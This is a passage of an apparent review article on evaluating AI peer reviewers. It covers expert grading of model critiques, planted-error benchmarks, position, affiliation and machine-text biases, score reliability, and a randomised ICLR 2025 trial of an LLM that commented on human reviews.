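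The scientists also agreed with one another least on significance. A second scientist graded 27 of the papers, and the two gave the same answer on correctness for 85.8% of items and on significance for 59.9%. Because the scientists graded most items correct, two people answering at random at the same rates would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic that is less sensitive to this imbalance, which gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. Averaging over 82 papers removes much of the noise in the grades, but not any preference the scientists shared for a particular kind of criticism.

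The grading wasn't blind either. The survey for each paper identified the AI reviewers, and the AI reviewers' items had a fixed layout of claim, quotation and comment. This layout probably helped the models when graders judged evidence, since the prompt required quotations and nobody had asked the human reviewers for any.

### The five-item cap and the choice of papers

Kim and colleagues told the agents to write at most five items, to include only significant ones and to sort them by importance. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8 items per review, compared with 4.2 for the agents. The cap probably makes it easier for the agents to get a high share of fully positive items, although the researchers describe it as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. A human who lists three serious problems and five typos has a share of 3 out of 8, while a model that stops after the same three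 problems has 3 out of 3.

The grades fit this explanation. When all the grades are pooled instead of averaged by paper, 47.8% of the top-rated humans' 1,139 graded items are fully positive. The scientists marked 166 of the 1,139 as correct but too minor to keep. Deleting those would raise the share to 55.9%, close to GPT-5.2's 58.6%. The humans received 544 fully positive grades in total, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. That may be why the scientists were less favorable to the models when asked about whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases, and the other two models' reviews in about 30%.

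The study also can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that should be rejected, because all 82 papers were eventually published. However, it used the manuscripts from before review, which still had the faults that reviewers later asked the authors to fix.

The papers came out between January 2020 and October 2025, and the models may have seen many of them in training, along with the public reviews. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites from the agents' search tool, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned. The scientists complained nine times that an AI reviewer had cited evidence from after the manuscript was posted. The AI reviewers could have found this evidence through web search rather than memorised it, but the human reviewers could not have used it.

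### How much the reviewers overlap

To find out whether reviewers raise the same points, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of items, each pair taken from different reviews of the same paper. Two items count as similar if they make the same criticism of the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, and the researchers corrected the results for its error rate.

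About 3% of pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers were similar, compared with 21% of pairs from two different AI models. The difference is real, but these percentages exaggerate it because they depend on review length. Two identical lists of four distinct criticisms match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two identical lists of nine match in 9 of 81 (11%). After adjustment for average length, a criticism in one AI review has about 0.9 counterparts in another model's review, while a human's criticism has about 0.3 in another human's. The overlap between AI reviewers is therefore roughly three times that between humans, rather than seven times.

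Replacing a panel of human reviewers with a panel of models would lose many of the humans' criticisms. Three AI reviewers together criticised 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer criticised, but made only 46.3% of that reviewer's criticisms. Replacing one human reviewer loses much less, since a single AI reviewer makes 27.1% of a human's criticisms and a second human makes 25.8%.

The models also raised points that no human reviewer had, and these made up 26% of their items (with a margin of error from 16% to 35%). The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, almost the same as for items that a human had also raised (84.4%), though slightly fewer of the new ones got the top grade for significance. Human reviewers probably notice most of the biggest problems, which leaves smaller ones for the models to find.

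### Recurring weaknesses

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of the scientists' free-text complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 categories. The most common, with 54 comments, was that the reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the fit parameters and simulation settings that an outsider would need to reproduce its result. The scientist replied that this was true but irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it. In another 46 comments, scientists complained about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

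A further 37 comments describe a reading error in which the model reports something as missing when the paper contains it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. The researchers attribute such mistakes to the agents' limited memory. When an agent has read more text than it can hold, it writes a summary and continues from the summary, losing details. The other frequent complaints were that the three AI reviews repeated one another (28 comments) and that they were vague or wordy (24).

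The scientists praised the AI reviewers mostly for work that humans skip because it takes too long, such as checking statistical assumptions (45 comments) and reading the submitted code (28). GPT-5.2 compared one physics paper's equations with its code and found that a reader couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had run. The scientist who graded this comment was impressed, and admitted to not regularly checking code because of the time it would take.

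### PeerReview Bench and newer models

Repeating 469 hours of grading for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, an automated version with 78 papers. A language model replaces the scientists as the judge. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's items that the judge considers fully positive. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive items that the AI reviewer also raises. The scores, with the usual cap of five items, were:

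| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 39.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8 | 35.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 32.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.7 | 36.3 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 29.7 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 41.5 |
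| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.6 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 |

Newer models didn't do better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about half as high as Gemini 3.0 Pro. The list doesn't include the models that Guo ran on ICLR 2027 submissions, which came several releases later.

The precision figures need some caution, because the judge rated GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 much higher than the scientists did. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's items fully positive, while the judge puts its precision at 88.9%. The corresponding figures are 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark scored new reviews, so the items aren't identical, but the prompt and the basic design of the agents were the same. Kim and colleagues had validated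 language-model judges by comparing them with the scientists item by item, and found about as much agreement as between two scientists. This kind of agreement can coexist with a large bias in favour of one company's models, so the benchmark is a poor substitute for the scientists' ratings for measuring how often a model is right.

One human reviewer raises only about a quarter of another's points, so no human would get near 100% recall. The recall of 39%, which the researchers see as far below the human ceiling, is therefore easy to misread. It isn't strictly comparable with the human figure, though, since recall counts only the human items that passed all three questions, and reviewers may be more likely to agree on those.

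Recall also depends on the cap on the number of items. When GPT-5.4 could write up to fifteen items, it wrote 7.4 on average instead of 3.6, and its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. Its precision also rose slightly, to 95.5%. This is some evidence that the cap doesn't make the models look better than they are, though it comes from the generous judge.

### Planting errors in papers

Expert grading can show that a criticism is right, but it can't show which errors every reviewer of a paper missed. Researchers can measure missed errors by planting the errors themselves. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which plants artificial contradictions, notes that this method also lets researchers control the type and severity of each error and prevents a reviewer with web access from looking up the answer. An earlier example, *FLAWS* (2025), has 713 errors that undermine a paper's key claims. GPT-5 did best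 of the models tested, identifying the error 39.1% of the time when it was allowed ten guesses.

The organisers of AAAI-26 used a similar method to test the system that reviewed their conference's submissions. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) took the LaTeX source of 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 introduce one error into each copy of a paper by rewriting a passage. They kept an edit only if the original passage was at the location the model gave and the edited paper still compiled. This produced 783 errors in five categories: story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance.

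The AAAI-26 system uses GPT-5 in stages, one for each category. The model can run Python code when it checks evaluations and correctness, and can search the web when it assesses significance. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. For comparison, the researchers generated reviews with a single prompt. A second model judged whether each review named the planted error and supported the criticism. Two people judged whether a reviewer should raise each of 35 randomly sampled errors.

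| Category | Errors | Single prompt caught | Staged system caught | Sampled errors both checkers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.7% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

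The staged system beat the single prompt in every category, most clearly on story. The significance stage caught 53.2% of the errors in its category, but the final review mentioned only 44.8%. The model apparently dropped some valid points when it merged its findings into one review.

The last column of the table makes the detection rates hard to interpret. Only 22 of the 35 sampled errors (63%) were accepted by both checkers. They agreed that nine were too minor to raise and disagreed about the other four. An ideal reviewer that caught every real error and ignored the rest might therefore score about 63%. The staged system scored almost exactly that, but it wasn't ideal, because it missed about a quarter of the correctness errors, and nearly all of the sampled correctness errors were real. The low detection rates for presentation and significance, however, could be partly due to planted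 errors that a reviewer would be right to ignore. The sample is small, so the share of planted errors that both checkers would accept could be quite different from 63%.

Biswas and colleagues also measured only how many errors the system caught, not how many false complaints it made, so a review that complained about everything would do well on their test.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false complaints, and they tested newer models. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors ranged from subtle (a change in the second decimal place) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). Each model worked once from a one-sentence request for a referee report and once from 978 lines of detailed instructions. The shares of errors caught were:

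| | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Error detection depends heavily on the choice of model and prompt. OpenReviewer, the small model trained on expert reviews, caught under 2% of the errors in both fields, including machine learning, the field its training reviews came from. Learning to imitate those reviews evidently didn't teach it to find errors in a paper.

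On the unaltered papers, language-model judges and automatic checks found fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints to be clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false more often. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Tools helped when the system had to use them. Claude Code with the long prompt had access to arXiv, the preprint archive, but never opened a cited paper, and it caught 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, a pipeline by Zubeldia and colleagues that has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 46.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned the literature.

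### What planted errors miss

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and found it hard to make them difficult enough. The models caught nearly everything in the first attempt, so Litvak made the errors harder by deleting text as well as changing it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the harder errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the pre-registration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system mentioned either omission.

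This weakness matters because real papers often fail when the authors leave something out, such as a control experiment they never ran. A changed number is easier to find because the rest of the paper usually still contains the original information. For example, a model can notice that an error planted in the abstract contradicts the results section. Authors who misunderstand their own method tend to make the same mistake throughout, so there is no contradiction to notice. Detection rates are therefore probably higher for planted errors than for real errors of the same seriousness.

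Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers either, as Litvak points out. If the models are worst at the most common types, a score of 71 out of 100 overstates how well they would do on real papers. One alternative is to test them on errors that authors really made. The SPOT benchmark, cited in *Tampered ML* (2026), uses published papers with corrections or retractions, although these include only the errors that somebody eventually found. *Tampered ML* asks a model to choose the sounder of two nearly identical experiment designs, which tests whether it understands the consequences of a design choice and not just whether it can spot an inconsistency.

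Novelty is even harder to test with planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, significance and missing controls because these generally have no clear right answer. The AAAI-26 benchmark included significance, but the checkers accepted fewer than half of the sampled errors in that category.

Litvak's pooled result, in which different systems caught different errors, seems to conflict with the heavy overlap that Kim and colleagues found. Review length probably explains the difference. Kim and colleagues allowed five items per paper, and models that each have to name the most serious problems will tend to name the same ones. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper in Litvak's test, which leaves much more room for models to differ. Of its 512 comments, 71 matched a planted error. Litvak didn't check the other 441, which could be real problems in the original papers or false alarms.

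### Good criticism and poor verdicts

AI reviewers look much better in these results than in the comparisons with conference decisions. GPT-5.2 wrote a higher share of useful criticisms than the best human reviewer of a *Nature*-family paper, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Part of the difference comes from the models and the information they had. The Automated Reviewer ran on a small model that read only the paper, while Kim and colleagues gave larger models the code, the supplementary files and web search. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Guo tested models newer than any of these, and several gave almost every paper the same rating.

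Judging a whole paper also requires more than finding a real problem and explaining it. The model has to decide how much all the problems matter and weigh them against what the paper contributes. The two most common complaints from the 45 scientists were about this weighing, and participants at AAAI-26 likewise named weak judgment of novelty and significance as the main fault of that system's reviews. A model with this weakness could give authors excellent comments and still be bad at deciding which papers to accept.

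A list of valid criticisms doesn't separate good papers from bad ones, either. Every paper in the study was good enough for the journal in the end, and the agents' prompt allowed them to report no problems, yet every AI review listed at least two. A weak paper might also get four or five valid criticisms, and the difference is whether any of them is fatal.

A model's score can also be inconsistent with its own criticisms. In Guo's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote critiques that contained reasons for a lower score but didn't lower its scores accordingly.

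The scientists checked each criticism against the paper, whereas the conference comparisons check a score against a noisy committee decision, which limits the measured accuracy of even a good reviewer. Kim and colleagues didn't ask their agents for scores, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5.2, which wrote the best criticisms, would also have given the most reliable scores.

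## Features other than quality that move the score

An AI reviewer's score can change even when the research in the paper stays the same. Researchers test for this by changing only one feature, such as the authors' institution or the paper's place in a list, and comparing the scores. Many of the experiments below don't fully follow this design. Some compare papers that differ in several ways at once, and much of the work on position bias tested language models on essays or chatbot answers instead of papers.

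### The order of two papers

Some AI reviewers compare two papers at a time and choose the better one, and a program turns these choices into a ranking. The choice can depend on which paper comes first in the prompt, a form of position bias. *Split and Merge* (2023), a general study of language models as judges, notes that this bias can't arise when a model scores each text on its own.

To measure the bias, researchers give the model each pair twice and swap the papers the second time. Let p₁ be the probability that the model chooses paper A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that it chooses A when A comes second. A model without position bias would have p₁ = p₂. Averaging the two orders corrects for the bias, as in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024), another general study:

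corrected preference for A = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

Suppose a model comparing two equally good papers, A and B, chooses whichever comes first 60% of the time. A wins 60% of comparisons when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, so averaging the two orders gives the correct 50%. Now suppose A is somewhat better, and wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The first paper still wins 60% of the time overall (70% when it is A, 50% when it is B), and the average preference for A is 60%. A researcher who used only one order would have found either that A was clearly better or that the two papers were equal.

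Some studies report how often the verdict changes after a swap, but this mixes bias with ordinary randomness. In the example with two equally good papers, the model picks whichever paper is shown first both times in 36% of trials (0.6 × 0.6) and whichever is shown second both times in 16%. The verdict therefore changes in 52% of trials, barely more than the 50% expected from unbiased guessing. The bias shows up only in the gap between 36% and 16%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists separate measures for how stable the verdicts are and how far the model favours a position.

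Averaging the results from both orders doubles the number of model calls. Researchers can use fewer calls by estimating the model's overall preference for the first position and subtracting it from every comparison. They can also randomise the order, so that the bias averages out over many comparisons, though it can still decide any single one. None of these methods can recover information missing from the model's answers. If the model always picks the first paper, for example, the corrected preference is 50% for every pair.

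### Order effects in experiments with papers

*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) ranked real papers by combining a language model's pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. Before any special training, the language model tended to rank papers with higher identification numbers lower, probably because the lower-numbered paper came first in each pair. Training the model on comparisons largely removed this bias.

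The order in which two papers are presented seems to have a larger effect when the papers are close in quality. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), a model's judgment of a pair of papers was more likely to stay the same after their order was swapped when their human review scores were further apart. The relationship was statistically significant but weak. The *Reward Modeling* survey reports the same tendency in language models that judge other kinds of text. If this holds generally, order matters most for borderline papers, where human committees also disagree most.

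Position bias can also appear when a model scores several papers in one prompt. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of five ICLR 2025 submissions at a time and asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each. Papers nearer the top of the list tended to get higher scores, even when the order was random. The correlation between position and score averaged −0.279 over seven runs. Given the spread of the scores, the first paper would score roughly 0.9 points higher than the fifth if the effect is the same at each step.

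In single runs with random groups, the scores correlated with human scores at only 0.28 to 0.34, so a paper's position in the prompt predicted its score about as well as its human scores did. Averaging three runs raised the correlation with human scores to 0.39, partly because each paper's position and the other papers in its group changed from run to run.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the effect of order may be larger or smaller in current models. General studies suggest that it varies a lot. On one set of student essays in *LCES* (2025), correcting for order raised agreement with human graders from 0.510 to 0.536 for Mistral-7B, a small model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's agreement hardly changed (0.648 before and 0.645 after), and swapping the order of the essays changed its verdicts less often than Mistral-7B's.

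*PARIKSHA* (2024) tested both human judges and a language model by repeating a tenth of its pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers with the two answers in reverse order. The human judges and the model each gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time. Chatbot answers are far shorter than research papers, and no study seems to have run the same test on human reviewers and language models with full papers.

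### Where a flaw appears in a long paper

Position could also matter within a single paper. A model might miss an error on page 20 that it would catch on page 2. Testing this would require planting the same error at several places in the same paper, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment with AI reviewers.

The existing experiments with planted errors can't show whether an error's location affects detection, because they vary the kind and severity of the error. In astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 79.5% of numerical errors but only 18.2% of citation errors. Citation errors may tend to appear in different parts of a paper from numerical ones, but catching them also requires knowing what another paper found, so the gap is weak evidence that location matters. Many planted errors also contradict a passage elsewhere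 in the paper, so a test of location would also have to control the distance between the two passages.

### Author affiliation

ICLR and NeurIPS hide authors' names from reviewers, but many journals don't. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (*JMIR AI*, 2026) tested whether authors' affiliations influence five open-weight models. The test used 200 published transplantation papers, 50 from each quartile of journals ranked by prestige. Each model read every paper once with no affiliation, once with a prestigious one (the US National Institutes of Health) and once with a less prestigious one (the Walter Reed Army Institute). The two institutions came from the top and bottom of a citation ranking. The model then guessed the quartile of the journal that published the paper.

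The study concluded that none of the models showed affiliation bias. The association between affiliation and quartile was not statistically significant for any model, although it came close for Qwen 2.5 (p = 0.054), and the effect sizes were very small. However, the published counts show a small difference in the same direction for all five models. The share of papers that each one put in the top two quartiles was:

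| Model | No affiliation | Prestigious | Less prestigious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.5% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.5% | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 14B) | 38.0% | 42.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 13.5% | 12.0% |

The prestigious affiliation had an advantage of 1 to 5 percentage points over the less prestigious one, about 2 points on average. The five differences are small and could all favor the prestigious affiliation by chance. But the study's test treated the three readings of each paper as if they came from different papers, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Counting how many papers moved up or down when only the affiliation changed would have been more sensitive.

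An advantage of 2 points is still small compared with the best-known estimate for human reviewers. The *JMIR AI* study cites an experiment by von Wedel and colleagues (2024), who combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject each pairing. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7% between higher- and lower-tier affiliations, while earlier research on human reviewers had found a gap of 12.5%. The comparison is rough because the human reviewers did not judge the same abstracts.

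The transplantation study is also weak evidence about reviewing, because predicting a journal's quartile differs from judging a paper. The models chose the correct quartile for 25% to 35% of papers, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed and scored 165 ICLR 2026 submissions with no affiliation, a high-prestige one or an invented low-prestige one. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, respectively, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Affiliation also had no significant effect on how many planted errors the models found. But the models' scores barely varied with paper quality either. Without figures, both models gave clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances average scores between 7.0 and 7.2, while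 human averages ran from 3.4 to 6.8. Because scores this uniform can't show much bias, the result may not apply to a model that uses more of the scale.

*Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that language-model reviewers were strongly biased against lower-ranked institutions and gave higher ratings to authors with more seniority or a longer publication history. In a few settings, models instead favoured authors from lower-ranked institutions or underrepresented groups, and the study suggests that fairness training may be the cause.

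Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measured. *Justice in Judgment* also looked at "soft ratings", which reflect the probability a model gives to each possible score as well as the score it prints, and found bias that the printed scores hid. For example, a model that is 90% sure of a 7 for one author and 60% sure for another will usually print a 7 for both. An experiment that records only printed scores could miss that difference unless it runs the model many times.

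### Text written by a language model

Several language models give higher scores to papers that a language model wrote. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write a paper from the keywords of each one. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all 200 papers in a simulated conference with three reviewers, a rebuttal and an area chair. The results were:

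| | Human-written | Machine-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score (out of 10) | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Papers scoring at least 6, the acceptance threshold | 49% | 78% |
| Wins between papers with the same keywords (8% were ties) | 26% | 66% |

The average gap is only 0.28 points, but it had a large effect on acceptance because so many papers scored close to 6. The preference for machine-written papers is also worrying because they contained no real results. To save time and cost, the researchers had a model predict the outcome of each experiment instead of running it.

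A preference for text by its own model family can't fully explain why DeepSeek-R1 gave higher scores to the papers written by DeepSeek models. On three of the topics, reviewer models from other companies also scored the machine-written papers higher than the human ones, ChatGPT-4o by 0.18 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.35 points.

Human judges did not share the model's preference for machine-written papers. The researchers took the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead and asked two people to compare each pair without knowing which paper was machine-written. The judges chose the human-written paper 17 times and the machine-written one 10 times, with three ties. Chance could easily produce this split, so it doesn't establish that humans prefer human-written papers. The pairs were also the most extreme cases, where the model was most likely to be wrong.

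These comparisons use different papers, so the machine-written ones might have had better ideas or clearer structure. In a second experiment in *LLM-REVal*, a language model rewrote human papers paragraph by paragraph and tried to change only the phrasing. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had rewritten 40% of the text. That gain is about as large as the gap between human and machine-written papers, which suggests that style explains much of the gap. The effect also gives an advantage to authors who polish their papers with a language model, as most conferences allow.

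### Length and figures

General studies have often found that language models prefer longer answers, but in *LLM-REVal* the machine-written papers scored higher than the human papers despite being shorter. They averaged about 4,600 words, compared with 5,500 for the human papers. The two groups also differed in vocabulary, sentence structure and authorship, so this doesn't show that shortening a paper would raise its score. A better test would pad or trim the same paper without changing its content, but nobody seems to have done this.

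Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini score 232 ICLR 2025 submissions from the title and abstract alone, and again with a machine-written summary of the full paper added. The summary was 200 to 300 words long, and the prompt for it asked for objective, factual text. Adding it raised the average score by 0.57 points and lowered the rank correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.28. A version with separate headings for results and limitations raised the average by 0.42 points and lowered the correlation to 0.31. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the machine-written style, and the summaries may also have lost important details.

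Figures had a similar effect on one of Alharbi's models. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B saw a paper's figures as well as its text, its average scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, much more than the difference between its scores for clear rejections and clear acceptances, and they rose for rejected papers too. Pixtral-Large's scores rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Both models found fewer planted errors with the figures. With an ordinary review prompt, the share they found fell from 11% to 6% for Qwen and from 18% to 14% for Pixtral. Half of the reviews the models wrote from text alone described figures they had never received.

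### Disclosed limitations and critical topics

Disclosing a study's limitations may give an AI reviewer criticisms to repeat. *Are We There Yet?* by Ye and colleagues (2024) is the usual source for this concern. According to Li and colleagues, who summarise it in their comparison of 12 models, it found that language models were 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that the authors had disclosed instead of finding new ones. The finding is about 2024 models and the text of reviews, and it doesn't show that disclosure lowers the score.

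Leaving limitations out can also count against a paper. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that Tyser and colleagues (2024) planted flaws in manuscripts and compared the models' scores before and after. The scores responded to several kinds of flaw, including overclaiming and too little discussion of limitations. An author therefore can't assume that deleting the limitations section will help. Measuring the net effect would require having models review the same paper with and without an honest account of its weaknesses.

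*LLM-REVal* examined whether AI reviewers undervalue papers on critical subjects such as bias, risk and attacks. Human-written papers with more negative words in the abstract, such as "bias", "threat" or "limitation", got lower scores, but machine-written papers with more of these words got higher scores. The words alone therefore can't explain the lower scores, and the researchers suggest that models react to a negative framing of the subject.

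The same study followed low-scoring papers through repeated revisions based on the AI reviews. Every machine-written paper reached the acceptance threshold within two revisions, but 5% of the human-written papers still fell short after five. The researchers take this as a sign that the model undervalues critical work that experts consider valuable. The record at ICLR gives this interpretation little support, because human reviewers had scored the papers that fell short only about 5 out of 10, and the conference accepted just one of them.

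### Variation between runs

A language model can give the same paper different scores when it reads it twice, because it chooses its words partly at random. Huang and Zhou measured this by having GPT-4o-mini score the abstracts of 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions three times. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers:

ICC = (variance between papers) / (variance between papers + variance from noise)

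The model's ICC was 0.417, compared with 0.327 for a single human reviewer at the same conference. This doesn't mean that the model is a more reliable judge, because the human figure measures how far different people agree, and real differences of opinion lower it. The model's figure measures how far one model agrees with itself. The closer human equivalent would be the same person reviewing a paper twice without remembering the first time.

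The model's low ICC is also partly due to how similar its scores were across papers. Repeated scores for a paper typically varied by only about 0.2 points, but fewer than 2% of papers scored below 7, so even small random changes could change the papers' ranking.

Averaging makes both kinds of score more reliable. If one score has reliability r, the mean of k scores has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

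This gives 0.66 for ICLR's average of about four human reviewers per paper. Three runs of the model would reach 0.68, but that figure measures only the model's agreement with itself.

Huang and Zhou found that averaging five runs of a model reviewer on 230 papers raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.396 to 0.482. But the model was lenient in every run, so agreement on which papers to accept, using a fixed threshold of 6, stayed at a κ of about 0.05 however many runs they averaged. Averaging also wouldn't remove a preference for machine-written text, because that preference would be present in every run too.

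The choice of opponents also adds noise to pairwise rankings. Huang and Zhou ranked all 11,513 submissions with 15 comparisons per paper, then added ten more per paper and ranked them again. The two rankings correlated at only 0.811, even though three fifths of the comparisons in the second came from the first.

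## Trials at real conferences

In most of the experiments so far, no conference acted on the AI reviews, but some conferences have used language models on live submissions. At ICLR 2025, a model commented on the human reviews. At AAAI-26, a model added its own review to every paper. At Agents4Science, a small conference for research done mainly by AI, three models determined which papers a human expert would read. Many reviewers also use language models on their own initiative, and several studies estimate how often they do so and how it shifts scores.

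### Feedback on human reviews at ICLR 2025

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a system that criticised reviews instead of papers. The researchers split 11,553 submissions into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews were selected for feedback. An hour after a selected reviewer posted a review, the system replied with comments that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see. The reviewer could then revise the review or ignore the comments.

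The system, called Review Feedback Agent, looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks. It read the paper and the text of the review, but not the scores. It made five separate calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. Two calls independently picked out problem comments and drafted a response to each, and a third merged the two lists. A fourth checked the merged list for accuracy and deleted anything superficial, and a fifth put the result into a standard format.

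Language-model tests then checked whether the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and followed the format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing. None of these tests checked that the feedback was true, so accuracy depended on the fourth call. The agent had to quote the paper directly before telling a reviewer that they had misunderstood something, so it rarely made such comments. Nearly half of its comments asked the reviewer to make a methodological concern more specific.

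One reviewer, for example, had asked only how the method performed on Llama. The agent pointed to a table of Llama 2 results and asked whether it answered the question. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead. The new question was more precise, but it also gave the authors something new to address when they had already answered the original question.

The agent commented on 18,946 reviews, fewer than the trial's headline figure of more than 20,000. The researchers had selected 22,467, but the agent found nothing to improve in 2,692, and its feedback on another 829 failed the tests.

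Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% made more than a trivial edit to their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This gap slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out the selected reviews that got no comments, most of which were good to begin with. Even if nobody edited any of those, 22.4% of all the selected reviews changed, so selection for feedback raised the share by at least 13 percentage points. The other effects were much smaller:

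| | Control group | Feedback group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the rebuttal | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

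Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals and replies as a sign of more engaged discussion. The extra length could also come from reviewers asking the authors for more work after the agent pressed for specific baselines and analyses.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is the best evidence that the reviews improved. However, all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received, and only about a quarter of reviewers who got feedback revised anything. The comparison also left out revisions that control reviewers made without feedback, which may have been improvements too.

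The difference of 1.5 points in acceptance rates is not statistically significant. With roughly 3,850 control papers and twice as many in the feedback group, the plausible effect ranges from a drop of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 3.3, so the trial rules out a large effect but not a modest one. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* gives the agent's goal as improving discussion between authors and reviewers, not advocating for or against a paper, so an unchanged acceptance rate isn't a failure by the organisers' own standard.

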